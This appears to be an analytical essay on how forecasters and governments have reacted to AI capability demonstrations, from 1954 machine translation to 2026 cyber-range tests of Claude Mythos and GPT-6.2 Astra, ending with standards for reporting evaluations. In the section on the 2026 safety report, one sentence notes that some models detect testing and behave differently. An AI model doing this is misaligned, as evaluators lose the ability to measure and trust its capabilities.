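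These forecasts match the older trend almost exactly. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated that METR's 50% horizon doubled about every 210 days historically but about every 135 days in 2025. If the 80% horizon doubles at the same rates, it would grow from 1.5 hours on 20 April to 3.5 hours at the end of December at the slower rate, or to 5.6 hours at the faster one. The medians therefore reflect little of the faster progress, which had lasted more than a year. This is the most convincing case of under-updating in these surveys, because the evidence of a faster trend was already public. Some panelists may still have known the recent trend and had reasons to expect a slowdown.

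Benjamin Todd, a LEAP panelist who had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, recognised a similar mistake in his own forecasts. He explains in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) that he often settled halfway between the old trend and the new one. In August 2025 he predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. His forecast was higher than most panelists', but the score had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

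Forecasts about mathematical research missed by more. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a larger gap between solving problems with known answers and making original discoveries. His caution was reasonable after the 2025 olympiad, but it led him to expect much slower progress than occurred.

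One LEAP result can't be scored properly. The survey asked experts what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose the "rapid" AI progress scenario as the closest match to events. The panel's first report described the average answer, 23%, as the chance of rapid progress by 2030, but the two can be very different. Suppose an expert thinks that rapid progress has a 10% chance, that 80% of the panel would recognise it if it happened, and that 10% would choose it even if it didn't. That expert should expect an average of 17% of the panel to choose it (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1), not 10%.

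After readers noticed the error, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report and its online summary. At least one participant had mistakenly answered the simpler question, and others probably had too, so correcting the wording can't fully recover what the experts believed. The error affected only one of 18 questions, but that question most directly concerned the overall speed of AI progress.

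### One-year forecasts for 2025

One-year forecasts have been more accurate. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most followed the website AI Digest, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

| Question | Starting figure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (1 = human experts' reference score) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
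| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, and the median for SWE-bench was too high. The largest benchmark error was 20 percentage points, on Cybench. Based on some forecasters' written explanations, Epoch AI suspects that many forecasters did not extend the existing trend, and that some expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that might attract scrutiny. The second reason is a misjudgment about disclosure rather than capability.

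The forecasters also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk to "high", but it did. They correctly thought its cybersecurity and autonomy ratings were more likely than not to rise.

An outdated starting figure explains part of the error in the revenue forecasts. The $4.7 billion dated from August 2024, and by the end of that year the companies' revenue was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the outdated figure. The same multiple of the newer figure would have been about $22 billion, which closes roughly 40% of the gap between the forecast and actual revenue. The rest of the gap arose because revenue grew nearly fivefold in a year, which few people expected.

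Outdated figures affected the benchmark forecasts too. Several weeks after the survey opened, its organisers raised some starting scores to reflect OpenAI's o3, which took the best FrontierMath result from 2% to 24%. Some people had already based their SWE-bench forecasts on the old starting score of 55%. Comparing forecasts from before and after the change could have shown how people reacted to o3, but the review gives only one median for each question.

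### Productivity and the economy

The clearest overestimate comes from a trial METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers chose 246 tasks from open-source projects they already worked on, and METR randomly allowed or banned AI tools for each task. Both the developers and outside experts expected AI to speed up the work. Even after finishing the study, the developers believed AI had reduced their working time by 20%, but as Willison recounts, it had increased their time by 19%. The 95% confidence interval for the increase ran from 2% to 39%, so the slowdown may have been slight, but the developers' estimate was well outside that range.

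These developers had used the tools themselves, so a misleading headline or video did not cause their error. Someone who sees AI write code in a minute that would take an hour by hand may easily overlook the time spent prompting, waiting and correcting mistakes.

METR started a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI reduced working time in this trial by 18% for ten of the original developers and by 4% for 47 new ones. The intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the first group and from 15% less to 9% more for the second, so both include no effect.

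Becker and colleagues consider even these estimates unreliable. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had left out some tasks for the same reason. One described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. The trial therefore probably missed the people and tasks that AI helped most, so the true speed-up was probably larger.

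People then spread the new result without its conditions. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) describes posts that presented the update as a finding of an 18% productivity boost. That figure covered ten developers and came from data that METR had called too compromised to rely on. Citing the 2025 slowdown as evidence about current tools would be equally wrong, because METR now thinks developers are probably working faster with AI than they were then.

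Surveys produce much larger estimates of the gains. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers in early 2026 how AI had changed their work. At the median, they reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. The gap between speed and value makes sense if people use AI for quick extras, such as a data dashboard, that they would otherwise have skipped. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in the trial had been. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so enthusiasts may be over-represented.

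In November 2026 METR ran a study in which participants could not choose their tasks. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people working with Anthropic's Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with Opus 4.6. This 1.8-fold speed-up compares two models on one task, so it can't show how either compares with working without AI.

Forecasters have underestimated AI use and revenue, but most have not underestimated AI's effect on the wider economy. Todd reports that most LEAP participants expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and by Todd's account the companies had reached $100 billion by July. But most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment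 by then.

Prominent public predictions have tended to expect AI progress too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives verdicts on five predictions. Four expected things too early, including that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The fifth, an olympiad gold medal, came true. The website deliberately collects the "loudest" predictions, so its 20% success rate can't represent forecasters in general. Todd also found company leaders slightly too optimistic. In his view, what they expected within six months usually happened within six to 18. Expert panels could still have been too cautious, because these findings are about other people.

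### Revisions after particular results

Two people can reasonably react very differently to the same result. Before the 2025 mathematics olympiad, Epoch AI set out which scores would reveal something new about AI and which would merely generate hype. Recording this in advance makes it harder to exaggerate a result's importance afterwards. After the gold-medal results, Epoch AI argued that they had mostly realised potential that was already visible. Gemini 2.5 Pro, released before the contest, had solved one problem of medium difficulty when allowed four attempts, and had come fairly close on two others. But the same results should have shocked a superforecaster who in 2022 had put the chance of a gold medal at 2.3%.

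Greenblatt's post is a rare record of someone's reaction to a disappointing launch. Before GPT-5 came out in August 2025, Greenblatt had seen fairly good arguments that METR's 50% horizon might have reached eight hours by then. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. Greenblatt concluded that progress in 2025 was probably somewhat, but not much, faster than the historical rate. Six months later, METR's estimate passed eight hours with Opus 4.6. Greenblatt's conclusion was reasonable given the evidence in August, and the faster progress that followed does not by itself make it an overreaction.

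In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, the LEAP panel estimated AI's impact on society by 2040, using a ten-point scale where credit cards rank at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Across both groups, 74% of people stayed within a point of their earlier answer, while 15% moved up by more than a point and 11% moved down by more than a point. These changes are small for nine months of rapid progress, but they don't show that the forecasters under-updated, because a person could think AI much more capable than before and still expect regulation, cost or slow adoption to limit its effects.

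The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has moved its dates both later and earlier. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, depicted AI taking over all programming work and then reaching superintelligence during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace on measurable questions. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised the estimate to about 75%.

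By the end of 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" was late 2029. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it for programming. Only part of the gap between 2027 and 2029 is a change of mind, because the scenario showed the course of events the group considered most likely, which was earlier than its median. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's date earlier, to mid-2028, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made another small move in that direction in August.

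A much larger change came in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the forecasters expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. With such a system, a company would do better using AI researchers alone than using the world's best human researchers without AI. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029.

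The main reason was a single report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted these figures into a 1.7-times speed-up from AI. Even the most aggressive version of their August forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

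METR's evidence has serious limits. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how much weight it deserves.

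To move a forecaster from 4% (odds of 1 to 24) to 50%, the report would have to be 24 times as likely if the speed-up were real as if it were not. Few estimates with such a wide range have a likelihood ratio that high. But the 4% came from a mathematical model, and a sensible forecaster also allows for the model being wrong. Someone who thought there was a 20% chance that the model was badly wrong, and who would in that case give the speed-up even odds, would have started at about 13% and needed a ratio of only about 6.6 to reach 50%.

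The group also extended the trend in Anthropic's share of automated research tasks, which gave a date of late 2027, and staff members' own estimates of their speed-up, which gave mid-2028. These methods are not fully independent of METR's, since much of the information comes from the same company. The group's main model gave February 2027, but only when Lifland and colleagues entered the 1.7 speed-up as a known value. A move towards earlier dates was justified, but the case for such a large move depends heavily on a figure that METR treats as uncertain.

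*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes many other people who also changed their forecasts after the report, though plenty remained sceptical. When several forecasters shift in the same direction because of one report, their agreement adds little to the evidence in that report.

### Weak and strong signals

In 1992 the psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky proposed that people pay too much attention to how striking evidence is and too little to how much of it there is. For example, people might know that a coin lands on one side 60% of the time, but not which side. Three heads in three tosses and ten heads in 17 are then equally good evidence that it favours heads. Heads lead by three in both cases, which multiplies the odds by 1.5³, or about 3.4. Yet people are more confident after the three straight heads.

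A flawless robot video is like the three heads, and a modest improvement across hundreds of test tasks is like the ten in 17. If people treat this evidence as they treat the coin results, we should expect them to overreact to the video and underreact to the test results. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler found that people overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones, which leads to the same prediction.

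LEAP's time-horizon forecasts fit the second half of that prediction, since the panel gave little weight to a faster trend supported by many models and tasks. The Cybench forecasters who ignored the published trend fit it too. Steinhardt does not, because he made good corrections to his forecasts after the strong signal of 2022. The METR and FRI pilot is also hard to reconcile with it, because participants sensibly treated a result they expected as less informative than one they didn't.

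Mistakes other than misjudging the strength of a signal explain the low forecasts about as well. People underestimated spending on training and worked from outdated figures. Todd adds that he had not appreciated how a steady rate of improvement looks on a percentage scale. If a score doubles at regular intervals, it takes as long to go from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster who adds the same number of points each year will fall far behind.

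There is hardly any direct evidence from AI for the first half of the prediction. Augenblick and Rabin found that geopolitical forecasters move their probabilities about 20% too much, which may reflect overreaction to minor news, but those forecasts were about elections and wars. None of these tournaments or surveys recorded people's probabilities before and after they watched a demonstration, such as a robot folding a shirt.

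## How have policymakers read such results?

Government officials seldom state probabilities in public, so over-updating is even harder to detect in them than in forecasters. But their speeches, budgets and orders are on record, and in four well-known cases we can compare these with what a demonstration showed and what happened later. A strong reaction doesn't prove that an official misread the result, because it can make sense to prepare for something unlikely.

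### Machine translation, 1954 to 1966

In New York on 7 January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer that translated more than 60 Russian sentences into English. The program had a vocabulary of about 250 words and six grammar rules, and its developers had chosen sentences that suited both. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown team, predicted that machine translation in important fields might be "an accomplished fact" within three to five years.

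American agencies wanted to read far more Soviet science than their translators could handle, and from 1956 they funded machine translation generously. Historians generally think the demonstration helped persuade them, though the Cold War would probably have brought the field some money anyway. The funding was meant to produce translations of ordinary scientific articles, which the demonstration had not attempted.

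After spending about $20 million, the agencies asked a committee of scientists, known as ALPAC, to review the results. ALPAC concluded in 1966 that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. It also compared recent machine translations of ordinary scientific text with the 1954 sentences, and found the older ones easier to read. This was because the 1954 team had picked easy sentences, not because the programs had become worse over the decade. ALPAC called such early results "deceptively encouraging".

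The committee saw no predictable prospect of useful machine translation, and American funding mostly stopped for more than a decade. Its judgment was about right for translations good enough to publish, but too pessimistic about rougher or narrower uses. The US Air Force began using a program called Systran on Russian texts in 1970, and from 1977 a Canadian system translated weather forecasts into French. Forecasts use few words and standard phrases, so a restriction much like the one in 1954 did little harm.

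### AlphaGo in Seoul and Beijing

AlphaGo finished its 4–1 win over Lee Sedol in Seoul on 15 March 2016. Two days later the South Korean government announced that it would spend 1 trillion won, about $860 million, on AI over five years. President Park Geun-hye said that Korean society was "ironically lucky", because it had learned the importance of AI from the "AlphaGo shock" before it was too late. Officials had reportedly been planning a research institute before the match, so AlphaGo may have affected the timing of the announcement more than its content.

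AlphaGo could only play Go, but Park's remark did not depend on its doing anything else. The match was good evidence that machine learning was advancing faster than many experts had expected, which is a reasonable basis for funding research. It was much weaker evidence about how much to spend or on what. The institute opened later that year with money from seven companies. Park lost office in a corruption scandal the following March, and her successor's government wrote its own AI strategy, so it is hard to say what the 2016 announcement achieved.

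In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked Chinese player, 3–0. Two months later China's government published a plan to make the country the world's leading centre of AI by 2030. The investor Kai-Fu Lee and others have called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957. Professors who had advised the government on AI told The New York Times that AlphaGo's earlier win over Lee Sedol had deeply impressed officials.

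However, the Chinese government had already listed AI among its priorities in a plan for the internet economy in July 2015, eight months before the Seoul match. The White House's reports on AI, from October 2016, gave Chinese planners another reason to act. The advisers' account is good evidence that AlphaGo mattered to some officials, but nobody can say what the later plan would have looked like without it. By 2024 China was the second-largest source of notable AI models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which would be unsurprising whether or not AlphaGo influenced the plan.

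### The AlphaDogfight trials

In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a contest between AI programs and then matched the winner against an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator. The program, from the small company Heron Systems, won 5–0. The aircraft could use only guns, and the program received exact information about its opponent's position and movement, which a real pilot has to work out by eye and from instruments. It also made head-on attacks that the Air Force forbids in training because they risk a collision.

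Mark Esper, the defence secretary, told a Pentagon symposium three weeks later that the result showed algorithms could "outperform humans in virtual dogfights". The word "virtual" conveyed the most important condition, the simulator, but the statement omitted the guns-only rule and the perfect information. Esper added that a contest with full-size aircraft would follow in 2024, and that AI's role was to support human decision-makers, not replace them.

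The Pentagon continued a research programme it had begun before the contest. AI software flew a modified F-16 in December 2022, and by September 2023 it was flying mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, somewhat earlier than Esper had said. Its dogfights had until then been limited to a simulator, for about three years. Safety pilots were on board but did not have to take over during the dogfights. DARPA did not publish the score, so the flights showed that the software could manoeuvre safely near another aircraft but not that it could still outfight a person.

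### Claude Mythos Preview and the banks

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user directed it to. Anthropic at first gave access only to selected companies that would use the model to secure important software. On the day of the announcement Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, met the heads of some of the country's largest banks.

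Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reports, citing people who knew about the meeting, that officials wanted to make sure banks were aware of possible risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions. Officials could reach that modest conclusion even with great uncertainty about what the model could do. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, said that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release "until our officials have figured everything out". Canada's central bank met major lenders that Friday, and the Bank of England was planning a similar meeting.

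The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models, had not yet published anything on Mythos. American officials had been in discussions with Anthropic before the release. Anthropic also described flaws the model had found in real software. In one case, the company's security team could make a hacker's website read data from another site, such as the victim's bank. This evidence came from real software rather than an artificial network, so the usual objection to a restricted test does not apply. Its weakness was that the developer had both produced and selected it.

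AISI's results came soon afterwards. AISI tests models on simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, where a model has to carry out a long attack from start to finish.

| AISI's report | Model | Simulated network | Full attacks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | None |
| May 2026 | Newer version of Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
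| May 2026 | Newer version of Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |

AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the 32-step attack on The Last Ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. But Mythos started with network access, nobody was defending the network, and there was no penalty for actions that would set off a security alert. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access, but AISI "cannot say for sure" whether it could attack well-defended ones.

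*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the second set of results followed about a month after the launch. The rise from three successes in ten attempts to six in ten could be luck, since two equally good versions would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. But the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* repeats that both networks were undefended and warns against reading any single benchmark result as a precise measure of capability.

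Testing on an undefended network is a more serious limit for some targets than for others. A large bank has a security team and monitoring tools, so such a network is a poor model of it. A small water company may have neither, which would make the test much closer to its real conditions.

### Was the alarm exaggerated?

The Decoder reports that some critics dismissed Anthropic's restrictions as overblown or as a publicity move. In June, Chris Meserole, who heads an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI, told a congressional subcommittee that the risks are real but that Mythos was in line with long-term trends and should not have surprised policymakers (Meserole, 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*). In early 2025, for example, researchers had forecast a score of 87% on a software-repair benchmark by early 2026, and Mythos scored 93%. AI agents had also been finding previously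 unknown flaws in real software since 2024.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates finding flaws from exploiting them, a distinction that explains much of the disagreement. On about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, Mythos was roughly seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval: three to 13 months). The evidence of a leap in finding flaws was weaker. Serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations were 262% above their 2025 average in May, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in computing credits for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. In curl, a heavily checked software library, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

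Meserole's examples mostly concern repairing software and finding flaws, so Mythos could have been close to the trend in those tasks and well ahead of it in exploiting flaws. The evidence only partly supported Anthropic's claim of a leap in both, but officials had some reason to take it seriously.

Their later measures went well beyond a meeting. Mueller (2026) reports in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* that Bessent helped shape an executive order that set up a voluntary review of advanced models and gave the Treasury a cybersecurity clearinghouse. The Commerce Department imposed export controls, and by late June Anthropic was negotiating to bring Mythos and its consumer equivalent, Fable, back online. As in South Korea, the demonstration made an existing concern more urgent. Banks had worried for years about an outage of Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's payment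 system, which carried more than $283 trillion in transfers in the first quarter of 2026.

### Stronger defences and real attacks

Later tests have removed part of the restriction. In *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), AI systems attacked networks whose machines had some defences, and were still far from reliable at carrying out a whole attack. By December, newer models were doing much better on a different network. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes AISI's hardest range so far. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers did not deliberately leave a route open. Both OpenAI models in the title succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

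GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the test network in all 12 attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that limit the public version. The test therefore addressed the objection that earlier networks were too easy, but not the objection that no one was defending the network.

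Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded to this result with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience. The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and its successors supports the phrase "step change", and reviewing defences is sensible even if a good security team would have stopped the model.

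Real-world attacks rose later than the warnings suggested. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, but that nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. At the start of November, the head of the NCSC still described an "unprecedented rise" as something to come (Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026). Three weeks later, the agency said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

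As Martin explains in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026), those attacks exploited familiar weaknesses, largely with widely available hacking software and either cheap open models or illegally resold access. They therefore do not confirm the April fears about Mythos in particular. But the quiet summer does not show that officials overreacted, because limited access to Mythos and months of rapid patching may have prevented some attacks, and nobody can count those.

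### When waiting is costly

A government can rationally act on a result it considers weak. If a danger would cause a loss of *L* and a precaution costing *C* would prevent it, the precaution is worth taking when the probability that the danger is real is above *C*/*L*.

| Precaution | Cost | Loss prevented if the danger is real | Worth taking above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn banks and check their systems | $10 million | $1 billion | 1% |
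| Delay a model's release by three months | $300 million | $2 billion | 15% |
| Ban models of that kind | $5 billion | $8 billion | 62.5% |

Suppose a test on an undefended network raises an official's estimate of the probability that a model threatens banks from 0.5% to 3%. The official should now warn the banks, even though the threat is probably not real, but 3% is far too low to justify a delay or a ban. We therefore can't infer from officials' actions alone that they believed the most alarming interpretation of a demonstration. To judge whether they misread it, we have to compare how disruptive their response was with how strong the evidence was.

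The April meeting passes this test easily. It took little effort to arrange because many of the bank chiefs were already in Washington for another event. Meeting before AISI's results were available gave banks an extra week to repair their systems. That week could matter if a rival might soon release a similar model, although waiting was less risky because Anthropic had not released its model to the public. Export controls are a harder case. They cost far more, and although AISI's results were available by June, they covered only undefended networks.

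One objection to this reasoning is that it rewards alarming claims. If an official relies on the developer's estimate of the loss, the threshold can become so low that almost any claim would pass. For example, if the developer says that the loss in the first row would be $10 billion, the threshold falls from 1% to 0.1%. A developer may welcome the attention, and repeated false alarms could lead banks to ignore the next warning.

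Officials can guard against this by asking how often a company would make the same claim if the danger were not real. Suppose it would announce a threat 90% of the time when there is one and 60% of the time when there isn't. The announcement is then only 1.5 times as likely when the threat is real, so an official who had put the chance of a threat at 2% should raise it to about 3%. A finding from a tester with nothing to sell should usually count for more. Flaws that other companies can confirm and repair are also much better evidence than a developer's general description of danger.

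The Mythos case suggests that companies don't always benefit from raising alarm about their models. Anthropic gained publicity, but within three months it was negotiating with the government to get its models back online. If companies expect controls whenever they report a dangerous ability, they will have a reason to test less or to describe their results more mildly. Officials would then receive too few warnings, which could be worse than receiving too many.

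### Advice in the 2026 safety report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 30 countries and international organisations helped guide, calls the same problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may adopt ineffective or harmful measures, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. Bengio and colleagues make no specific policy recommendations, but they warn that broad restrictions on AI for cyberattacks could also hold back defenders, who need many of the same tools to find and repair flaws.

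The report says that the "evaluation gap" can make a system look more useful than it is, but that cybersecurity tests can also understate the danger. A tester may fail to draw out a model's full ability, or a model may get stuck where a human attacker could easily have helped it. Some models can also tell when they are being tested and behave differently. These problems make it very hard to prove that a system lacks a dangerous ability, and several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out such an ability.

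Bengio and colleagues call their survey of AI capabilities a static snapshot, and it was soon out of date. The report, published in February 2026 and based on evidence from before December 2025, listed mathematical problems that require novel insight among the things most experts agreed AI could not solve. Seven months later, OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. A government that had used the February list to plan for the rest of the year would have underestimated AI, even though the list was a careful summary of the evidence.

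## What should a report of a demonstration state?

Officials can take a test's conditions into account only if the people who ran it wrote them down. Roboticists, AI researchers and governments have all drawn up lists of what to record.

One of the older lists of what to disclose comes from a July 2012 post about robot videos on the robotics website Hizook, which Payne (2012) summarised a few days later in *Hizook on video ethics in robotics research*. Hizook wanted researchers to tell viewers whether a person, a fixed script or the robot's own software was in control, and how much they had sped up the footage. They should also mention any outside equipment that tracked the robot or planned its movements, and any cable that held it up, powered it or carried data. The worry was that people will see no reason to fund work on a problem they think researchers have already solved. Most of this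 information would fit in a caption, such as "remote-controlled, shown at four times real speed". Payne's summary doesn't mention failed takes or the robot's familiarity with the room, though leaving these out can mislead viewers just as badly.

A test of a language model involves far more settings than a caption could hold. The most detailed list of what to report is STREAM, a standard for the reports that companies publish with new models. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out its 28 criteria in *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. They began with benchmarks on chemical and biological misuse because security experts have studied it thoroughly and there seemed to be more agreement than in most fields about what level of AI ability would be dangerous. They think it would be fairly easy to extend the standard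 to other subjects, such as cybersecurity.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by ISED, the Canadian government department responsible for the country's AI safety institute, gives a much shorter list of minimum items for tests of any kind. The post is part of a series by an international network of such institutes. For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) used 52 papers and 12 interviews to decide what a report should contain. They then built an online tool that fills in as much of the report as it can from published sources.

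| Item | STREAM | ISED | Evaluation Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The threat, and the scores that would count for or against it | The question asked and the context of use | Goals and the ability tested |
| System | Exact version and active safeguards | Version and settings | One consistent name for each model |
| Elicitation | Prompts, tools, attempts, and limits on time and text | Prompts and settings | A warning if settings are missing |
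| Scoring | Number and type of questions, who graded them, and how far graders agreed | Method, and human checks on automatic grading | The exact subset and scoring rule behind each score |
| Uncertainty | Margin of error and number of runs | Confidence interval | Differences between sources' scores |
| Comparison with people | Who they were, how testers recruited them, and their scores | Not among the minimum items | Baselines chosen before the test |
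| Interests | No separate criterion | The evaluator's ties to the developer | Whether the developer or an outsider reported the score |

### What the test can show

Under STREAM (McCaslin et al.), a report must name the danger a test concerns, including who might misuse the model and how, and explain why the test is a suitable measure. It must also give a sample question and state whether the question is typical. STREAM also calls for developers to state which scores would be strong evidence for or against a dangerous ability, and whether they chose those scores before running the test.

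In one of their invented examples, a developer tests a model on multiple-choice questions about laboratory problems, on which science students score 60%. The developer states in advance that a score below 60% would be strong evidence against expert-level ability, but a higher score only weak evidence for it. This is reasonable because answering such questions is probably much easier than helping with real experiments. A model without expert ability could easily score above 60%, but a model with it would almost never score below. In terms of likelihood ratios, a low score should change a forecast a lot and a high score only a little.

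ISED also asks evaluators to explain whose use of the model the test represents. A test with one attempt per question may represent an ordinary user, but it shows little about what a criminal could get from the model by rephrasing the same request hundreds of times. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, also advises evaluators to state what a test leaves out. A medical licensing exam, for example, leaves out conversation with a patient.

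### Which system, and with what help

STREAM requires a report to state the exact version of the model tested. If the company released a different version, the report must also estimate how much the two versions' abilities differ. The exact version matters because developers keep improving models under the same name, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview between AISI's two rounds of tests. The report should also state which safeguards were on and how often the model refused to answer, because a low score may reflect refusals rather than a lack of ability.

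Another invented example from McCaslin and colleagues illustrates how much elicitation can affect a score. A model averages 47.3% under standard conditions, 52.6% with additional supporting software, and 63.7% when it also has a larger budget and the testers keep the best of five attempts. A company could truthfully put any of these scores in a headline. Even with all three, readers cannot tell whether the larger budget or the extra attempts helped more, because the last step changes both.

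Testers who compare several models also have to decide whether to give them all the same prompt. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the scoring should always be the same, but the prompts may differ if the aim is to find each model's best performance. Testers who adjust a prompt should record what they changed, why, and how it affected the score. Without that record, readers can't tell whether a model scored higher because it was better or because testers put more work into its prompt.

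STREAM has no separate criterion for human help during a test. This omission hardly matters for multiple-choice questions, but a version of the standard for robots would need one. Such a criterion would also have been essential for the 2024 olympiad systems, which relied on people to translate the problems.

### Scores, attempts and comparisons

ISED recommends a confidence interval for almost every score. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a second model that answers 87 correctly may be no better. Even if the second model got the same 83 right and four more, the difference could be luck, since four coin tosses all land the same way one time in eight.

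The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has also drafted advice on benchmarks, which it opened to public comment in January 2026 with *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft covers choosing a benchmark, running the test, and analyzing and reporting the results. Its advice on analysis and reporting is to estimate uncertainty, share details and data, and qualify claims.

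In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the group that had measured AI agents' reliability urged NIST to go further and make repeated runs of each task a basic requirement. Two agents may both succeed 70% of the time, but one might always fail the same tasks while the other fails unpredictably. A company can avoid giving the first agent the tasks it fails, but it can't do this with the second. The group also wants claims to specify whether a person would check the agent's work.

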